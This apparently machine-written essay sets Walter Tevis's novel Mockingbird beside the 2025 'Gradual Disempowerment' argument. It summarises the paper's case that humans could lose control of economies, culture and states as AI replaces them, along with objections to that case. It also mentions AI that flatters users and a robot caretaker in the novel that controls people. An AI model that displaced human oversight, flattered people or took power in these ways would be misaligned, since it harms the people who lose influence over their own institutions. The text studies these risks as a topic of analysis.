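# Walter Tevis's Mockingbird and the argument that people could lose control to AI gradually

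## What happens in Mockingbird and what Tevis said it was about

*Mockingbird* (1980) is a science-fiction novel by the American writer Walter Tevis about a future United States in which robots look after a dwindling, drugged population that can no longer read. People in the novel have lost control of their world without any revolt by the machines. In January 2025, Kulveit, Douglas and others argued that AI could lead to a similar outcome through gradual disempowerment, a lasting loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states that comes from AI replacing people in many small steps rather than from a sudden takeover.

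Tevis (1928–1984) taught English for most of his working life, first in Kentucky high schools and then at a university in Ohio. Readers knew him for *The Hustler* (1959), about pool players, and *The Man Who Fell to Earth* (1963), about a stranded alien. *Mockingbird*, his third novel, came out seventeen years later. The trade reviewer Kirkus Reviews (1979) lists it for January 1979, but Shirley Williams wrote in a Louisville *Courier-Journal* profile that Doubleday had published the book that month and that Tevis would turn 52 the next. SF Encyclopedia's *Tevis, Walter* gives his birthday as 28 February 1928, which puts publication in January 1980. The novel earned a Nebula nomination, and Bantam paid six figures for the paperback rights.

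### The world of the novel

The story takes place in the twenty-fifth century, mostly in a nearly empty New York where weeds grow through the sidewalks. The robots come in numbered models, or Makes. Most are what Tevis calls morons, machines fit for one narrow job, such as the front door of the Empire State Building, which can talk and open. A Make Seven can run a school. Engineers built the Make Nine, the most advanced model, by recording the brain of one brilliant, melancholy colleague named Paisley. They erased his memories and as much of his personality as they could from the recording, then put copies into a hundred bodies grown from living tissue. BingeBooks' *Mockingbird*, a reprint of the opening chapter, includes Tevis's dry remark that engineers less imaginative than Paisley decided which parts of his mind were "useful".

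The handover from people to machines is mostly over when the book begins, and Tevis spends few words on it. In the first chapter, published in Spanish in *El pájaro burlón* (1982), factories keep making robots that take over more and more of the work of government, education, medicine, law, planning and manufacturing, without anyone seizing control. Tevis gives some of the detail through the career of Robert Spofforth, the last surviving Make Nine robot. Spofforth starts out emptying ashtrays in a school. Then he manages the distribution of synthetic dairy products in Akron, oversees the production of the last few thousand private cars, and heads the corporation that makes "thought buses", the eight-seat vehicles that replace them. He moves to New York as director of Population Control, and ends up as dean of New York University because the computer that used to run it has broken down.

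Machines are breaking down everywhere in this world. At Population Control, Spofforth struggles with failing computers that no human remembers how to repair and no robot is programmed to understand. At the school, some of the Make Four workers sometimes break down, and there is never enough repair equipment, so the management keeps a few old men to fill in. One of them, a gin-soaked sweeper called Arthur, remembers when robots were fewer and less clever. He tells Spofforth that people are now so stupid that it makes you want to cry, and that he is glad there is still some intelligence around, even in a robot. He says of the students, "I wouldn't want any of those dumb illiterates to be running the show."

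Human officials still exist but do little. Spofforth's provost and dean of studies tell him that a man has telephoned about "reading", a word they barely recognize, and admit that they forgot to record the call. They also mention three student suicides as routine business.

Schools teach the young Inwardness, Privacy, Self-fulfillment and Pleasure through televised lectures and slogans such as "Don't ask—relax", "Alone is best" and "Quick sex is best". Students sit by themselves in Privacy rooms, smoking marijuana and watching abstract patterns on wall-sized televisions. It is rude to look another person in the eye, and an offence to live with someone or to read. Most people carry tranquillising pills called sopors, which they take when they feel uneasy. In the opening chapter, an old woman brushes against Spofforth in the street, sees that he is a Make Nine, apologises twice and takes a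 sopor.

Paul Bentley, the human whose journal makes up much of the book, is a university teacher, and his ignorance shows how much people have lost. In an excerpt published on the website The Portalist, he notes that nineteen is the highest number he can remember using. He keeps seeing "1918" in old films and wonders whether there was once a war that lasted 1,918 days. He works out that the man and woman in a filmed family are the parents of all the children, and he is shocked that these people took the risk of caring so much for one another. In the same excerpt, two young men and a woman set fire to themselves outside a shoe store on Fifth Avenue, smiling and evidently drugged. A few passers-by stop to watch, and Bentley leaves when the smell gets bad. He has heard that this happens often, and always in threes.

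There are also no children, partly because of Spofforth. Bentley sees the same five children at the Bronx Zoo week after week, wearing white shirts, eating ice cream and shouting happily about the elephant, and he begins to suspect that they are robots put there to reassure the visitors. Then a title card in a silent film mentions a baby, and he realises that he can't work out how long it has been since he saw a real one.

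### The plot

Spofforth wants to die. The other ninety-nine Make Nines killed themselves or went mad, so his makers made him unable to kill himself as long as there are human beings to serve. Every year he climbs the Empire State Building and tries to throw himself off, but his legs always stop two feet short of the edge. He carries scraps of Paisley's dreams and longings. He has never got over a girl in a red coat he saw at the school in his first year, who has long since grown old and died.

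Bentley, the man who telephoned, taught himself to read at his university in Ohio. While sorting a collection of old pornographic films there, he found a sealed box containing four children's readers, a set of flash cards and a film of a teacher writing words on a blackboard for her class to repeat. He played the film over and over until he understood that the marks stood for words and, later, that letters stood for sounds. He now wants to teach others to read, but Spofforth refuses and sets him to work in a basement, reading the title cards of silent films into a recorder.

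In the zoo's reptile house Bentley meets Mary Lou Borne, who ran away from her school and lived for a time with an old man who remembered something of the earlier world. She takes no pills. When he asks whether the python is a robot, she says she thinks they all are. She also believes that the Detectors, the machines meant to catch offenders, no longer work. Bentley teaches her to read and they move in together. But Spofforth, the last working Detector, has Bentley arrested for cohabitation, reading and teaching reading.

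Bentley goes to a prison where inmates do industrial work, some of it in a shoe factory. Mary Lou, who is pregnant by him, has to live with Spofforth in an imitation of marriage. Bentley eventually escapes and travels back across an almost deserted country, staying for a while in an old shopping mall with a Christian community that respects him because he can read the Bible aloud. By the time he reaches New York, Mary Lou has given birth to a daughter, Jane. Bentley, Mary Lou and Spofforth go up the Empire State Building together, and there the couple help Spofforth to die. They plan to leave for California with Jane.

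### Tevis's own account

The fullest interview with Tevis about the book took place in October 1981 in the stairwell of a Berkeley bookshop, according to *The Probabilities Archive*, a page from KPFA, the radio station that broadcast it. The magazine *Brick* printed the transcript in 2003. Tevis told Wolinsky, Davidson and Lupoff in *An Interview with Walter Tevis* that *The Man Who Fell to Earth* was about his becoming an alcoholic and that, for him, "Mockingbird's about coming out of alcoholism", though he did not insist that readers take it that way. The opening scene drew on his own suicide attempts and on *King Kong*, which had moved him greatly as a small boy. The sopors and the slow return of feeling in Bentley and Mary Lou clearly fit this account. *An author's middle-aged 're-awakening'*, Friedman's 1981 profile for the *San Francisco Examiner*, also linked the characters' coming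 off their drugs to Tevis's coming off drink. Tevis also told Friedman that Spofforth was what his mother had wanted him to be: intelligent, handsome, controlling and sexless.

Tevis told Wolinsky and colleagues that the illiteracy in the novel came from his twenty-five years of teaching English. He did not mainly blame new technology. He said Americans were not reading books in 1949, when he began teaching, and still were not in 1981. Television had made things worse, he said, but people had filled their lives with other garbage before it came along.

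Tevis called his science fiction, more or less, parable. "Science fiction is a way of looking at the world today," he told Friedman. In a third interview, published in the journal *Extrapolation* in the winter of 1985, he described *Mockingbird* as a way of using the materials of science fiction to write about spiritual life in the present, not as an attempt to predict the future. References disagree about who conducted this interview. Some credit Earl G. Ingersoll, but the State University of New York's catalogue entry for Tevis, Fitz Gerald and Parshall's *Walter Tevis* (1980) records a conversation on video dated 27 March 1980, and a bibliographic listing gives the printed version as Fitz Gerald and Parshall's *A Conversation with Walter Tevis* (1985), with 1980 as its year. The article is therefore very probably a transcript of the video, and Ingersoll may have edited it.

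Reviewers at the time readily saw their own society in the novel. Kirkus Reviews called it skillful but grumpy, and read it as a warning about where Americans' current vices would lead if they persisted. It listed these as stupefying television, quick sex, zero population growth, drugs, "me-ism", excessive privacy and the avoidance of responsibility. The review is careless about the plot. It calls Bentley "Bradley" and has Spofforth hire him to teach reading, which Spofforth actually refuses to allow. It is still useful evidence of how the book struck a reader in 1979, mostly because television is the only machine on its list. In this reading the robots are a consequence of the decline, and a fairly lucky one, since nothing else works.

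Tevis partly agreed with the complaint about grumpiness. He thought *Mockingbird* sometimes weakened into an attack on television and the modern world, and he was not sure he believed everything he had put into it. He told Wolinsky and colleagues that he did believe "it is very bad for people to find substitutes for living their lives". The blog Science Fiction Ruminations, which admires the novel, finds the same weakness in the passages where Tevis explains why society declined.

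All this makes it hard to claim that Tevis predicted the risks of AI. When asked where things in the book came from, he mentioned a classroom, his drinking and the film *King Kong*. He said that he never researched anything. Robots interested him because a writer can draw strong feeling out of a character who is not human, as he thought *King Kong* and *Frankenstein* had done, and he offered no theory of what automation does to a society. If his invented world resembles the one that Kulveit, Douglas and others describe, the most likely reason is that addiction and dependence on machines work in similar ways. Each offers relief now and leaves a person less able to do without it later. Someone who had experienced addiction could portray dependence on machines convincingly without having thought much about computers.

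Whatever Tevis intended, one angry character in the novel, Bentley, blames automation directly. Biblioklept's *They had given robots to the world with the lie that they* (2023) reprints a passage in which he looks closely at a robot's face for the first time and decides that its makers lied when they promised to free people from drudgery so that they could "grow and develop inwardly". He compares robots to the weapons that once nearly destroyed the world, which people had also called a necessity, and concludes that whoever made such a thing must have hated human life.

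Tevis was less inclined to look for a culprit. In the Berkeley interview, Lupoff suggested that the novel portrayed an odd sort of tyranny, in which people are coaxed rather than forced into accepting domination. "And nobody much is doing it," Tevis replied. The United States government rarely appears in the novel, and when it does, it is a silly voice coming out of a computer. Tevis said that the people in the novel could do almost anything they liked, but that none of them knew it.

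## How the gradual disempowerment argument works

Tevis said of the tyranny in his novel that nobody much was doing it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) explain how real societies might reach a similar condition. They argue that it would be enough for companies, governments and private people each to find it sensible to hand over one more task, even without a sudden jump in what AI can do. A version of the paper, *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), appeared in the proceedings of ICML, a major machine-learning conference.

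The argument has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states now give people roughly what they want, though nothing in their nature guarantees it.
2. Two things maintain this societal alignment. One is explicit control, as when people vote, strike or choose what to buy. The other is implicit alignment, the pull towards human interests that exists because these systems need human work and thought.
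3. As AI replaces that work and thought, both weaken, and the systems may stop providing what people want.
4. Some systems already reward results that harm people. AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Failure in one system makes failure in the others more likely. A company can turn its wealth into political influence, for example, and its influence into more wealth.
6. If the systems drift far enough, people can no longer command resources or affect outcomes, and may not even be able to keep themselves alive.

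The argument depends mostly on its second step. Kulveit and colleagues think governments and markets may serve people more because they need them than because of elections and consumer choice. David Duvenaud, a co-author, told the careers-advice group 80,000 Hours that "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." Governments have needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers, companies have needed staff and customers, and ideas have depended on people to believe and repeat them. Following the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, Kulveit and colleagues trace public education and wider political rights partly to states' need for skilled workers and motivated armies.

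People can still be treated very badly within that limit. Slaveholders, for example, needed the people they enslaved. So the argument also depends on Duvenaud's claim in the interview that freedom and private property have been the best way to achieve growth for the last two or three centuries. States treated people well because free people produced more. If AI produces even more than free people do, states no longer have that reason to treat people well.

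### The economy

Kulveit and colleagues start with the United States, where labour receives about 60% of GDP and consumer spending makes up about 70%. People do most of the producing and most of the buying, and they can buy mainly because they earn wages.

Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year, of which 60 go to workers as wages and 40 to the owners of capital. Households spend all their wages and a quarter of the capital income, so consumer spending is 60 + 10 = 70. Now suppose AI reduces labour's share to 10 while output and spending habits stay the same. Owners receive 90, and households spend 10 + 22.5 = 32.5. About two thirds of production now goes to buyers other than households, perhaps companies buying chips and power stations. A boycott that cuts consumer spending by a tenth now removes about 3 units of demand instead of 7. A general strike, which would once have stopped nearly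 everything, now leaves most of the economy running.

Economic growth can make this change hard to notice. If output in the example quadrupled, household spending would reach 130, almost double the old level, while its share of the economy stayed at 32.5%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off but lose their share of influence. People who live on wages would do worse. Total wages would be 40, and output would have to grow sixfold to bring them back to 60.

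In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer meet even their basic needs. AI-run businesses might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and markets might stop supplying goods that only people want. Early pay rises would be poor evidence against this, because in a simplified model in the paper, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

Several pressures push companies towards AI. A firm that insists on human approval is at a disadvantage once its rivals' AI systems make faster and better decisions. AI is also easier to scale, because a human expert needs years of training, while copying a trained model takes only computing power. Regulation makes human labour more expensive, since employers must pay minimum wages and social security contributions and meet safety standards, while AI systems carry few such costs.

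The fourth pressure, anticipatory disinvestment, starts before AI can do the work. A student who expects AI to translate everything in ten years doesn't train as a translator, and an agency that expects the same stops taking trainees. When the agency later decides whether to automate, it has fewer good translators to keep, which makes automation more likely even if AI has improved less than expected.

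At first, this may not look like people losing to machines. In *Who's in Charge?*, a study of conversations with the AI model Claude, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) expect people to compete with human-AI teams before they compete with AI agents working alone. Douglas and Duvenaud also co-wrote the study.

### Culture and the state

The paper's argument about culture uses ideas from evolutionary theory. Beliefs, customs, songs and recipes spread from person to person, and some spread better than others. Useful ones often helped the communities that held them. Harmful ones could spread too, but a practice that ruined its followers tended to vanish when their community lost out to others. Because ideas needed people to carry them, there was a limit to how destructive a lasting idea could be.

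AI could remove that limit by writing, recommending and consuming cultural material itself. An ideology that harmed its human followers could then persist without them. The paper's early example is "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became part of the training data for later models, and models from other companies can now take on the character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, and companies now usually adjust their products to keep it out, so people were still in control. But it is a cultural pattern that lasted partly because machines reproduce it easily.

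Real countries provide something closer to a test of the argument about the state. Political scientists call a country a rentier state when its government gets more of its income from outside sources, such as oil revenue, than from taxing its people. Such a government can ignore most citizens as long as it keeps the elites and the army loyal. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would be in a similar position. In the invented economy above, with a flat income tax, the share of revenue that comes from wages falls from 60% to 10%.

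AI could also free governments from their dependence on human police, soldiers and clerks, whom even oil states still need. These people can refuse orders or stand aside during an uprising, and automated surveillance and weapons could take away that check. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Duvenaud for 80,000 Hours, summarizes him as calling liberal democracy a historical "aberration" that arose because states needed educated, free citizens to compete with one another.

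Oil doesn't always have this effect. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the same comparison to argue for taxing AI use before governments lose their reason to care about citizens, but overstates it. It says most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is not true of Saudi Arabia or Oman. Many citizens of those two countries live comfortably but have little say in government, which is closer to relative disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar under AI. Elections might continue while politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law is.

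### Why one system may not rescue another

Taxing the machines and sharing the money could restore household spending, but people who had lost their economic hold over the state would then depend on it for income. In the invented economy, the state would have to collect 50 of the 90 units of capital income and hand them out to bring household spending back to 70, so half of everything produced would reach people through the government. Kulveit and colleagues call this a shifted burden, because the repair to the economy leaves people more dependent on a government that has less reason to listen to them.

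"Gradual Disempowerment" gives two more examples of this difficulty. A government that protects people from manipulative AI content also gains power over what they may read and say. Giving citizens more direct power over the government would leave it more exposed to AI's effects on the culture.

The paper sorts remedies into four groups:

- Measurement would track AI's share of GDP, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of new laws.
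- Limits on AI would include compulsory human oversight of critical decisions, restrictions on AI ownership of assets, and progressive taxes on AI revenue.
- Measures to strengthen people's influence would include faster democratic procedures and AI delegates that argue for a person's interests.
- Basic research would ask how a whole civilisation of people and AI systems could go on serving human values.

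Kulveit and colleagues expect the limits to be mostly stopgaps, because firms and countries that ignore them would gain an advantage over those that don't. They write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the paper and agrees that nobody has offered a good solution.

### Earlier versions of the idea

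Parts of the argument are more than twenty years old. Kulveit and colleagues cite a 2002 article in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed ways humanity could lose its future, including a slow erosion of its core values through evolutionary development. In 2014 Bostrom imagined a civilisation that keeps growing after consciousness has disappeared from it, a "Disneyland with no children". In a 2019 essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano warned of a "slow-rolling catastrophe" as machine learning made society better at getting what it can measure. In *A gradual disempowerment reading list*, Collins (2026) names Christiano's essay as a precursor of the 2025 paper.

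Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell described the economic version in 2023. Companies automate to work faster, then prefer to deal with other automated companies because those are faster too. Eventually they supply one another in a closed loop, which Critch and Russell call a "production web". Since the companies no longer need people as workers or customers, they have no business reason to protect human well-being.

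In Atoosa Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, from 2024, manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, economic disruption and lost rights each weaken society a little, until a triggering event makes it collapse. The scenario in the 2025 paper doesn't require a collapse, because economies and states could keep running efficiently after people had stopped mattering to their operation.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) offers the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 as a partial precedent for gradual loss of control. Automated trading had been spreading for years when one large sell order set off selling by high-speed algorithms. US share indices plunged, wiping out almost $1 trillion in value, and rebounded, all in less than half an hour. The episode fits Kasirzadeh's idea better than the gradual disempowerment argument, because slow automation led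 to sudden failure but people didn't lose control of the stock market.

### Objections and replies

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of self-described rough notes, Davidson (2025) makes the most detailed objection from within AI safety, accepting much of the mechanism but disputing who would lose power. Davidson points out that even if wages vanish, people will still own capital. AI could invest on their behalf, and governments could tax anything that AI systems earned for themselves. People with money would also decide which culture sells. Unless the AI is misaligned, meaning that it doesn't do what its makers and users want, Davidson thinks the likely result is extreme concentration of power in a few people. Davidson guesses that everyone losing power even though AI is well aligned is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused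 by misaligned AI.

Kulveit replied in the comments that ownership gives people less control than it seems to. Property rights depend on a state to enforce them, and people may not control money collected in their name. Britain's tax office is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king no longer decides what it collects or how to spend it. Kulveit also rejected the idea that buyers control culture, because culture shapes what buyers want.

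Another commenter objected that English kings didn't lose their powers quietly. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I and later drove out James II, which looks more like a violent takeover than gradual disempowerment. The objection seems right about the history, but it doesn't refute Kulveit's main point that a legal title can outlast the power that once went with it.

In the original notes, Davidson also tries to make the strongest case for the paper, imagining some twenty leading AI companies and several rival blocs. In this scenario, customers prefer AI that flatters them, and people who profit from handing over control adopt beliefs that justify it. The few who want honest warnings can't persuade the rest. Davidson found this more convincing than expected, but still unlikely. The objection narrows the paper's conclusion, but most people would still have lost control if a small group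 of owners and officials kept it.

Davidson also asks whether handing decisions to AI is bad at all, if the AI is well aligned and more competent than people. Collins points out that research since the 1950s has shown that statistical prediction can beat human judgement in some fields, and says people should want those benefits. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes how humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only when people have lost both their influence and any realistic way to get it back, so dependence alone doesn't qualify.

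That test bears on another of Davidson's arguments, that a gradual problem leaves time to respond. The time helps only while the means of responding still work. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, relies on those means when it answers that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues also expect elections to survive, but they worry that votes will matter less once the government no longer needs the voters.

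Matthew Barnett, commenting under Kulveit's (2025) forum post of the paper, asked whether gradual and peaceful disempowerment might even be good. The aristocracy lost influence during the industrial revolution, and few people now regret it. But aristocrats could invest in the new industries or take jobs in them, while people whom AI outperformed at everything would have no similar way to regain influence.

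Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues from sociology that Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh both describe feedback that makes things worse but leave out feedback that would slow or reverse the process. In Jedlička's view, both treat the public as passive while society declines, though real publics resist. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811–12, farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and unions in the creative industries have struck for protection against AI. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge, because the European Union, China and the United States regulate AI so differently. People may also split into those whose living depends on AI and those who have lost out because of it, and the two groups may come into open conflict.

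People's reactions to the AI they expect could become strong enough to redirect its development before AI becomes as capable as they fear. Jedlička calls the point at which this happens a "social singularity". A warning about disempowerment could then help to prevent it.

Jedlička is right that "Gradual Disempowerment" spends little time on organised resistance, but goes too far in saying that the 2025 paper considers only feedback that makes things worse. The paper also considers attempts at correction, in its discussion of shifted burdens, and argues that they can backfire. The historical examples of resistance are also less encouraging than they first appear. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove that leverage. Resistance would therefore have to come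 early, while people still had it. Jedlička allows that events could follow the gradual path for a long time before a sudden revolt, but by then it might be too late for a revolt to succeed.

Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, accepts the slow decline but sees the main danger as people losing the ability to think critically, make decisions and care for one another, because machines do these things for them. Krook doesn't treat this as an alignment problem. On this view, people could lose their autonomy even if the economy and the state kept giving them everything they asked for.

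## How people lose their agency in Forster, Huxley, Bradbury and Tevis

Krook fears that people could get everything they ask for and still lose the ability to run their own lives. This is an old theme in fiction. E. M. Forster wrote about it in "The Machine Stops" (1909), Aldous Huxley in *Brave New World* (1932) and Ray Bradbury in *Fahrenheit 451* (1953). *Mockingbird* has something in common with all three.

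In Forster's story, collected in *The eternal moment, and other stories* (1928), people live alone in identical underground rooms. At the press of a button, a worldwide system called the Machine brings them food, music and medicine, and lets them see one another. Vashti, who lectures to a distant audience from her armchair, is content with this life. Her son Kuno climbs to the surface without permission, and the Machine's repair system, the Mending Apparatus, drags him back down. According to Temporary Culture's *E. M. Forster. The Eternal Moment. 1928*, Forster meant the story as a "counter-blast" to H. G. Wells, who had written hopefully about scientifically run societies.

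In *Brave New World*, a World State grows people in bottles, sorts them into castes before birth and trains them to like their place. People take a drug called soma to relieve any unhappiness that remains. In *Fahrenheit 451*, firemen burn books and the houses they find them in, while most people watch television on their living-room walls. One fireman, Guy Montag, starts to read the books he is supposed to burn.

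| | "The Machine Stops" | *Brave New World* | *Fahrenheit 451* | *Mockingbird* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What takes over | One system that meets every need | A world government | Mass entertainment, then a state that burns books | Robots and computers |
| Who wanted it | Nearly everyone, for comfort | The rulers | The public, then the state | Nobody in particular |
| What keeps people content | Comfort, talk, worship of the Machine | Conditioning and soma | Television, speed, pills | Sopors, television, Privacy |
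| What people lose | Strength, direct experience, knowledge of the whole system | Strong feeling and independent judgement | The habit of reading | Reading, repair skills, family life |
| Who could reverse it | Nobody underground | The rulers | A few people who remember books | Spofforth, or people who learn to read |
| How it ends | The Machine fails and its people die | The system continues | Bombs destroy the city and survivors start again | Spofforth dies and one family leaves New York |

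### Who wanted it

Nobody in Forster's world plans to hand control to the Machine. The Central Committee mostly announces changes that people are ready for. When it abolishes the respirators that let people breathe on the surface, hardly anyone objects, because going there has come to seem vulgar. A few lecturers complain that they can no longer study their subjects, until they find that a lecture on the sea is just as well received when they compile it from older lectures. "No one confessed the Machine was out of hand," Forster writes. Tevis's tyranny is similar in that hardly anyone is behind it.

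Huxley's rulers know what they are doing. Mustapha Mond, one of the ten World Controllers, can give a reason for every feature of the system. In the OpenTextBC edition of the novel, he says that people "get what they want, and they never want what they can't get." LitCharts' *Brave New World* notes that he freely admits society sacrificed great art and deep emotion for stability, and that he thinks the sacrifice was worthwhile. Soma also began as an official project. In the lines reprinted in Shmoop's *Brave New World Mustapha Mond Quotes*, two thousand pharmacologists and biochemists receive subsidies, and six years later the drug is in commercial production.

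Mond's government also stops machines from replacing workers. It leaves thousands of plans for labour-saving inventions unused. Factories could synthesise all the food, but the government keeps a third of the population on the land because farming takes longer. An experiment with a four-hour working day in Ireland led only to unrest and greater use of soma. Huxley's people still have jobs despite losing their freedom, whereas in *Mockingbird* robots do nearly all the work.

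Bradbury blames the public first. Montag's captain, Beatty, explains that books and magazines grew blander to avoid offending anyone, and that people lost interest in them before any official banned anything. "It didn't come from the Government down," he says in the extract in Talking People's *Suggested Reading*. Beatty has a motive to believe this because he burns books for a living, but Faber, a retired English professor who hates what has happened, tells Montag much the same thing. LitCharts' *Fahrenheit 451* also stresses that the change was gradual, as the culture became faster and shallower.

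Tevis is closer to Bradbury here than readers might expect from his use of robots. Science Fiction Ruminations quotes a list from *Mockingbird* of six reasons for the fall in population: fear of overpopulation, better sterilisation techniques, the disappearance of the family, a preoccupation with "inner" experiences, a loss of interest in children, and a wish to avoid responsibility. Sterilisation is the only technology on the list, and most of the other reasons are things people felt or wanted. Robots are not on the list, and neither is Spofforth, who once ran Population Control and has his own reason for wanting the human race to end.

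### What keeps people content

Mond boasts that soma has "all the advantages of Christianity and alcohol; none of their defects." Tevis's sopors closely resemble soma. In a 2009 article in *Utopian Studies*, John Hickman counted *Mockingbird* among seven twentieth-century "drug dystopias", in which invented drugs help make people docile or maintain an oppressive order.

Soma works much better than sopors, though. Most people in the World State are cheerful, and John, the character who kills himself, grew up outside it. In the other three works, suicide is common among people who supposedly have nothing to complain about. Vashti sometimes asks for euthanasia after a lecture has gone badly, but the Machine refuses because deaths may not exceed births. Montag comes home to find his wife, Mildred, nearly dead from an overdose of sleeping pills. The technicians who revive her tell him they handle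 nine or ten such cases a night. According to an Encyclopedia.com article on *Fahrenheit 451*, Montag realises that something has happened to everybody when he sees how casual they are. Tevis's university officials are equally casual about their three dead students.

This makes Huxley's society the hardest of the four to argue against. Forster, Bradbury and Tevis can all show that their people are miserable underneath, but Mond's critics have to explain what is wrong with a world where most people really are happy.

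### What people can no longer do

Forster explains step by step how people lose the ability to look after the Machine. Its designers left full directions, but each of their successors mastered only part of them. The better someone knew their own job, the less they understood their neighbours' jobs, until "there was not one who understood the monster as a whole."

Then faults appear. Vashti hears gasping sighs in her music and complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, which promises a repair. She threatens to go to the Central Committee, but it accepts complaints only through the committee she is talking to. After a while she hears the sighs as part of the melody. People get used to mouldy artificial fruit, stinking bathwater and bad rhymes from the poetry machine in the same way. When the beds stop appearing, they finally panic, but they calm down when the committee admits that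 the Mending Apparatus itself needs mending. A famous lecturer asks everyone to wait patiently for the apparatus to recover, since it has treated them so well in the past.

Tevis's machines decay in a similar way, and some keep running long after their work has stopped being useful. Fantasy Literature's *Mockingbird by Walter Tevis* mentions a factory where robots endlessly build toasters that don't work. Forster's airships cross the world nearly empty because it is easier to keep them flying than to stop them.

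Forster and Tevis disagree about what reading can do. Everyone in Forster's world can read, and every room contains the Book of the Machine, which Vashti kisses when she is frightened. It has instructions for every contingency, but they only cover which button to press, so the book is useless once the buttons stop working. Tevis and Bradbury put far more faith in books. Bentley learns about history, love, plants and mechanical repair from reading. Forster is probably more realistic about large technical systems, because one determined reader could learn to mend a toaster, but a system that once needed thousands of specialists would need thousands again.

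Three of the four societies also weed out people who might cause trouble. Forster's Machine has unusually strong babies killed at birth, and the Committee won't let Kuno become a father. Huxley's hatcheries stunt the lower castes before birth. Science Fiction Ruminations notes that Mary Lou's intelligence in *Mockingbird* should have led to her death, either at birth or when someone noticed it.

Mary Lou survives partly because so little in Tevis's world still works. The Detectors are broken, and a faulty robot at the zoo gives her sandwiches. These failures make it easier for people in *Mockingbird* to escape, because they can still live without most of the machines. Forster's people depend on the Machine even for the air they breathe.

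### A caretaker that wants to die

The robot Spofforth is the largest difference between *Mockingbird* and the older books. Sallis (2000), in *Books*, calls the novel a "black-humor narrative of a robot's death wish". Spofforth wants to die but can't while there are people to serve, so every birth may prolong his unhappiness. Forster never shows that the Machine wants anything. His character Kuno says that "if it could work without us, it would let us die," but Kuno may just be angry.

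He is also the person most able to keep the city going. In a passage that Science Fiction Ruminations quotes, he thinks that without him New York "might have no longer functioned at all". The people in the novel therefore depend on someone who would be better off if they died out. None of the other three works has anyone quite like him. Mond could change his society and chooses not to, but he believes he is acting for its good.

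### How the four stories end

In Forster's story, the Machine's communication system fails without warning, and Vashti and Kuno die together in the dark as an airship crashes through their city. Kuno, who has met people living on the surface, is sure that they will never rebuild the Machine, but Vashti expects that "some fool will start the Machine again, tomorrow." Huxley's World State easily survives its few rebels. Bradbury's Montag escapes to a group of people who have memorised books, and they set out to rebuild after a nuclear attack destroys the city. *Archival Domination in Fahrenheit 451* gives this account of the ending and also reports that the critic Robert Wilson sees no escape from manipulation by the screen. Montag's escape is at least a partial exception, although his group only got the chance to rebuild because of a war.

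An UnHerd essay on Forster contrasts Huxley and Orwell, who leave readers no hope, with Forster, Bradbury and the Russian novelist Yevgeny Zamyatin, who leave some. *Mockingbird* belongs with the more hopeful books, and is gentler than Forster's or Bradbury's because people can begin again without a city being destroyed first. But Bentley, Mary Lou and a baby are a very small beginning for a species that has nearly stopped reproducing. Colin Greenland, reviewing the novel in the journal *Foundation* in 1980, found the ending too easy.

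### What critics compared Mockingbird with

Critics have mostly compared *Mockingbird* to famous dystopias. The publisher's page at Penguin Random House (2022) quotes the *San Francisco Chronicle* as saying the novel "could be considered an unofficial sequel to Fahrenheit 451", and the *Los Angeles Times* as finding elements of *Brave New World*, *Superman* and *Star Wars*. The idea of a sequel makes sense because Bradbury's firemen still have readers to hunt, while in Tevis's world most people barely know the word "reading". In 2021 the novelist Silvia Moreno-Garcia compared the book loosely with *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, *Fahrenheit 451* and *WALL-E*, the 2008 animated film in which robots look after people who have grown too fat to walk.

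In a bibliography of science fiction about law, Contreras (2022) argues that Tevis reversed a convention. In *Brave New World*, *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and Ayn Rand's *Anthem*, society suppresses the individual in the name of the group, but in *Mockingbird* the trouble comes from "enforced introversion". The entry mistakenly sets the story in the twenty-third century and calls Bentley "Bernard", the name of a character in *Brave New World*.

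Contreras is right about the contrast with Huxley, whose citizens learn that everyone belongs to everyone else. But Forster imagined the same kind of isolation seventy-one years before Tevis. When an airship attendant puts out a hand to stop Vashti falling, Vashti is outraged, and the attendant apologises for not having let her fall. Forster's characters avoid touch only by custom, while Tevis's can go to prison for living together. Enforced privacy helps to explain why families disappear and nobody organises in *Mockingbird*, but not why people let robots take over their work in the first place.

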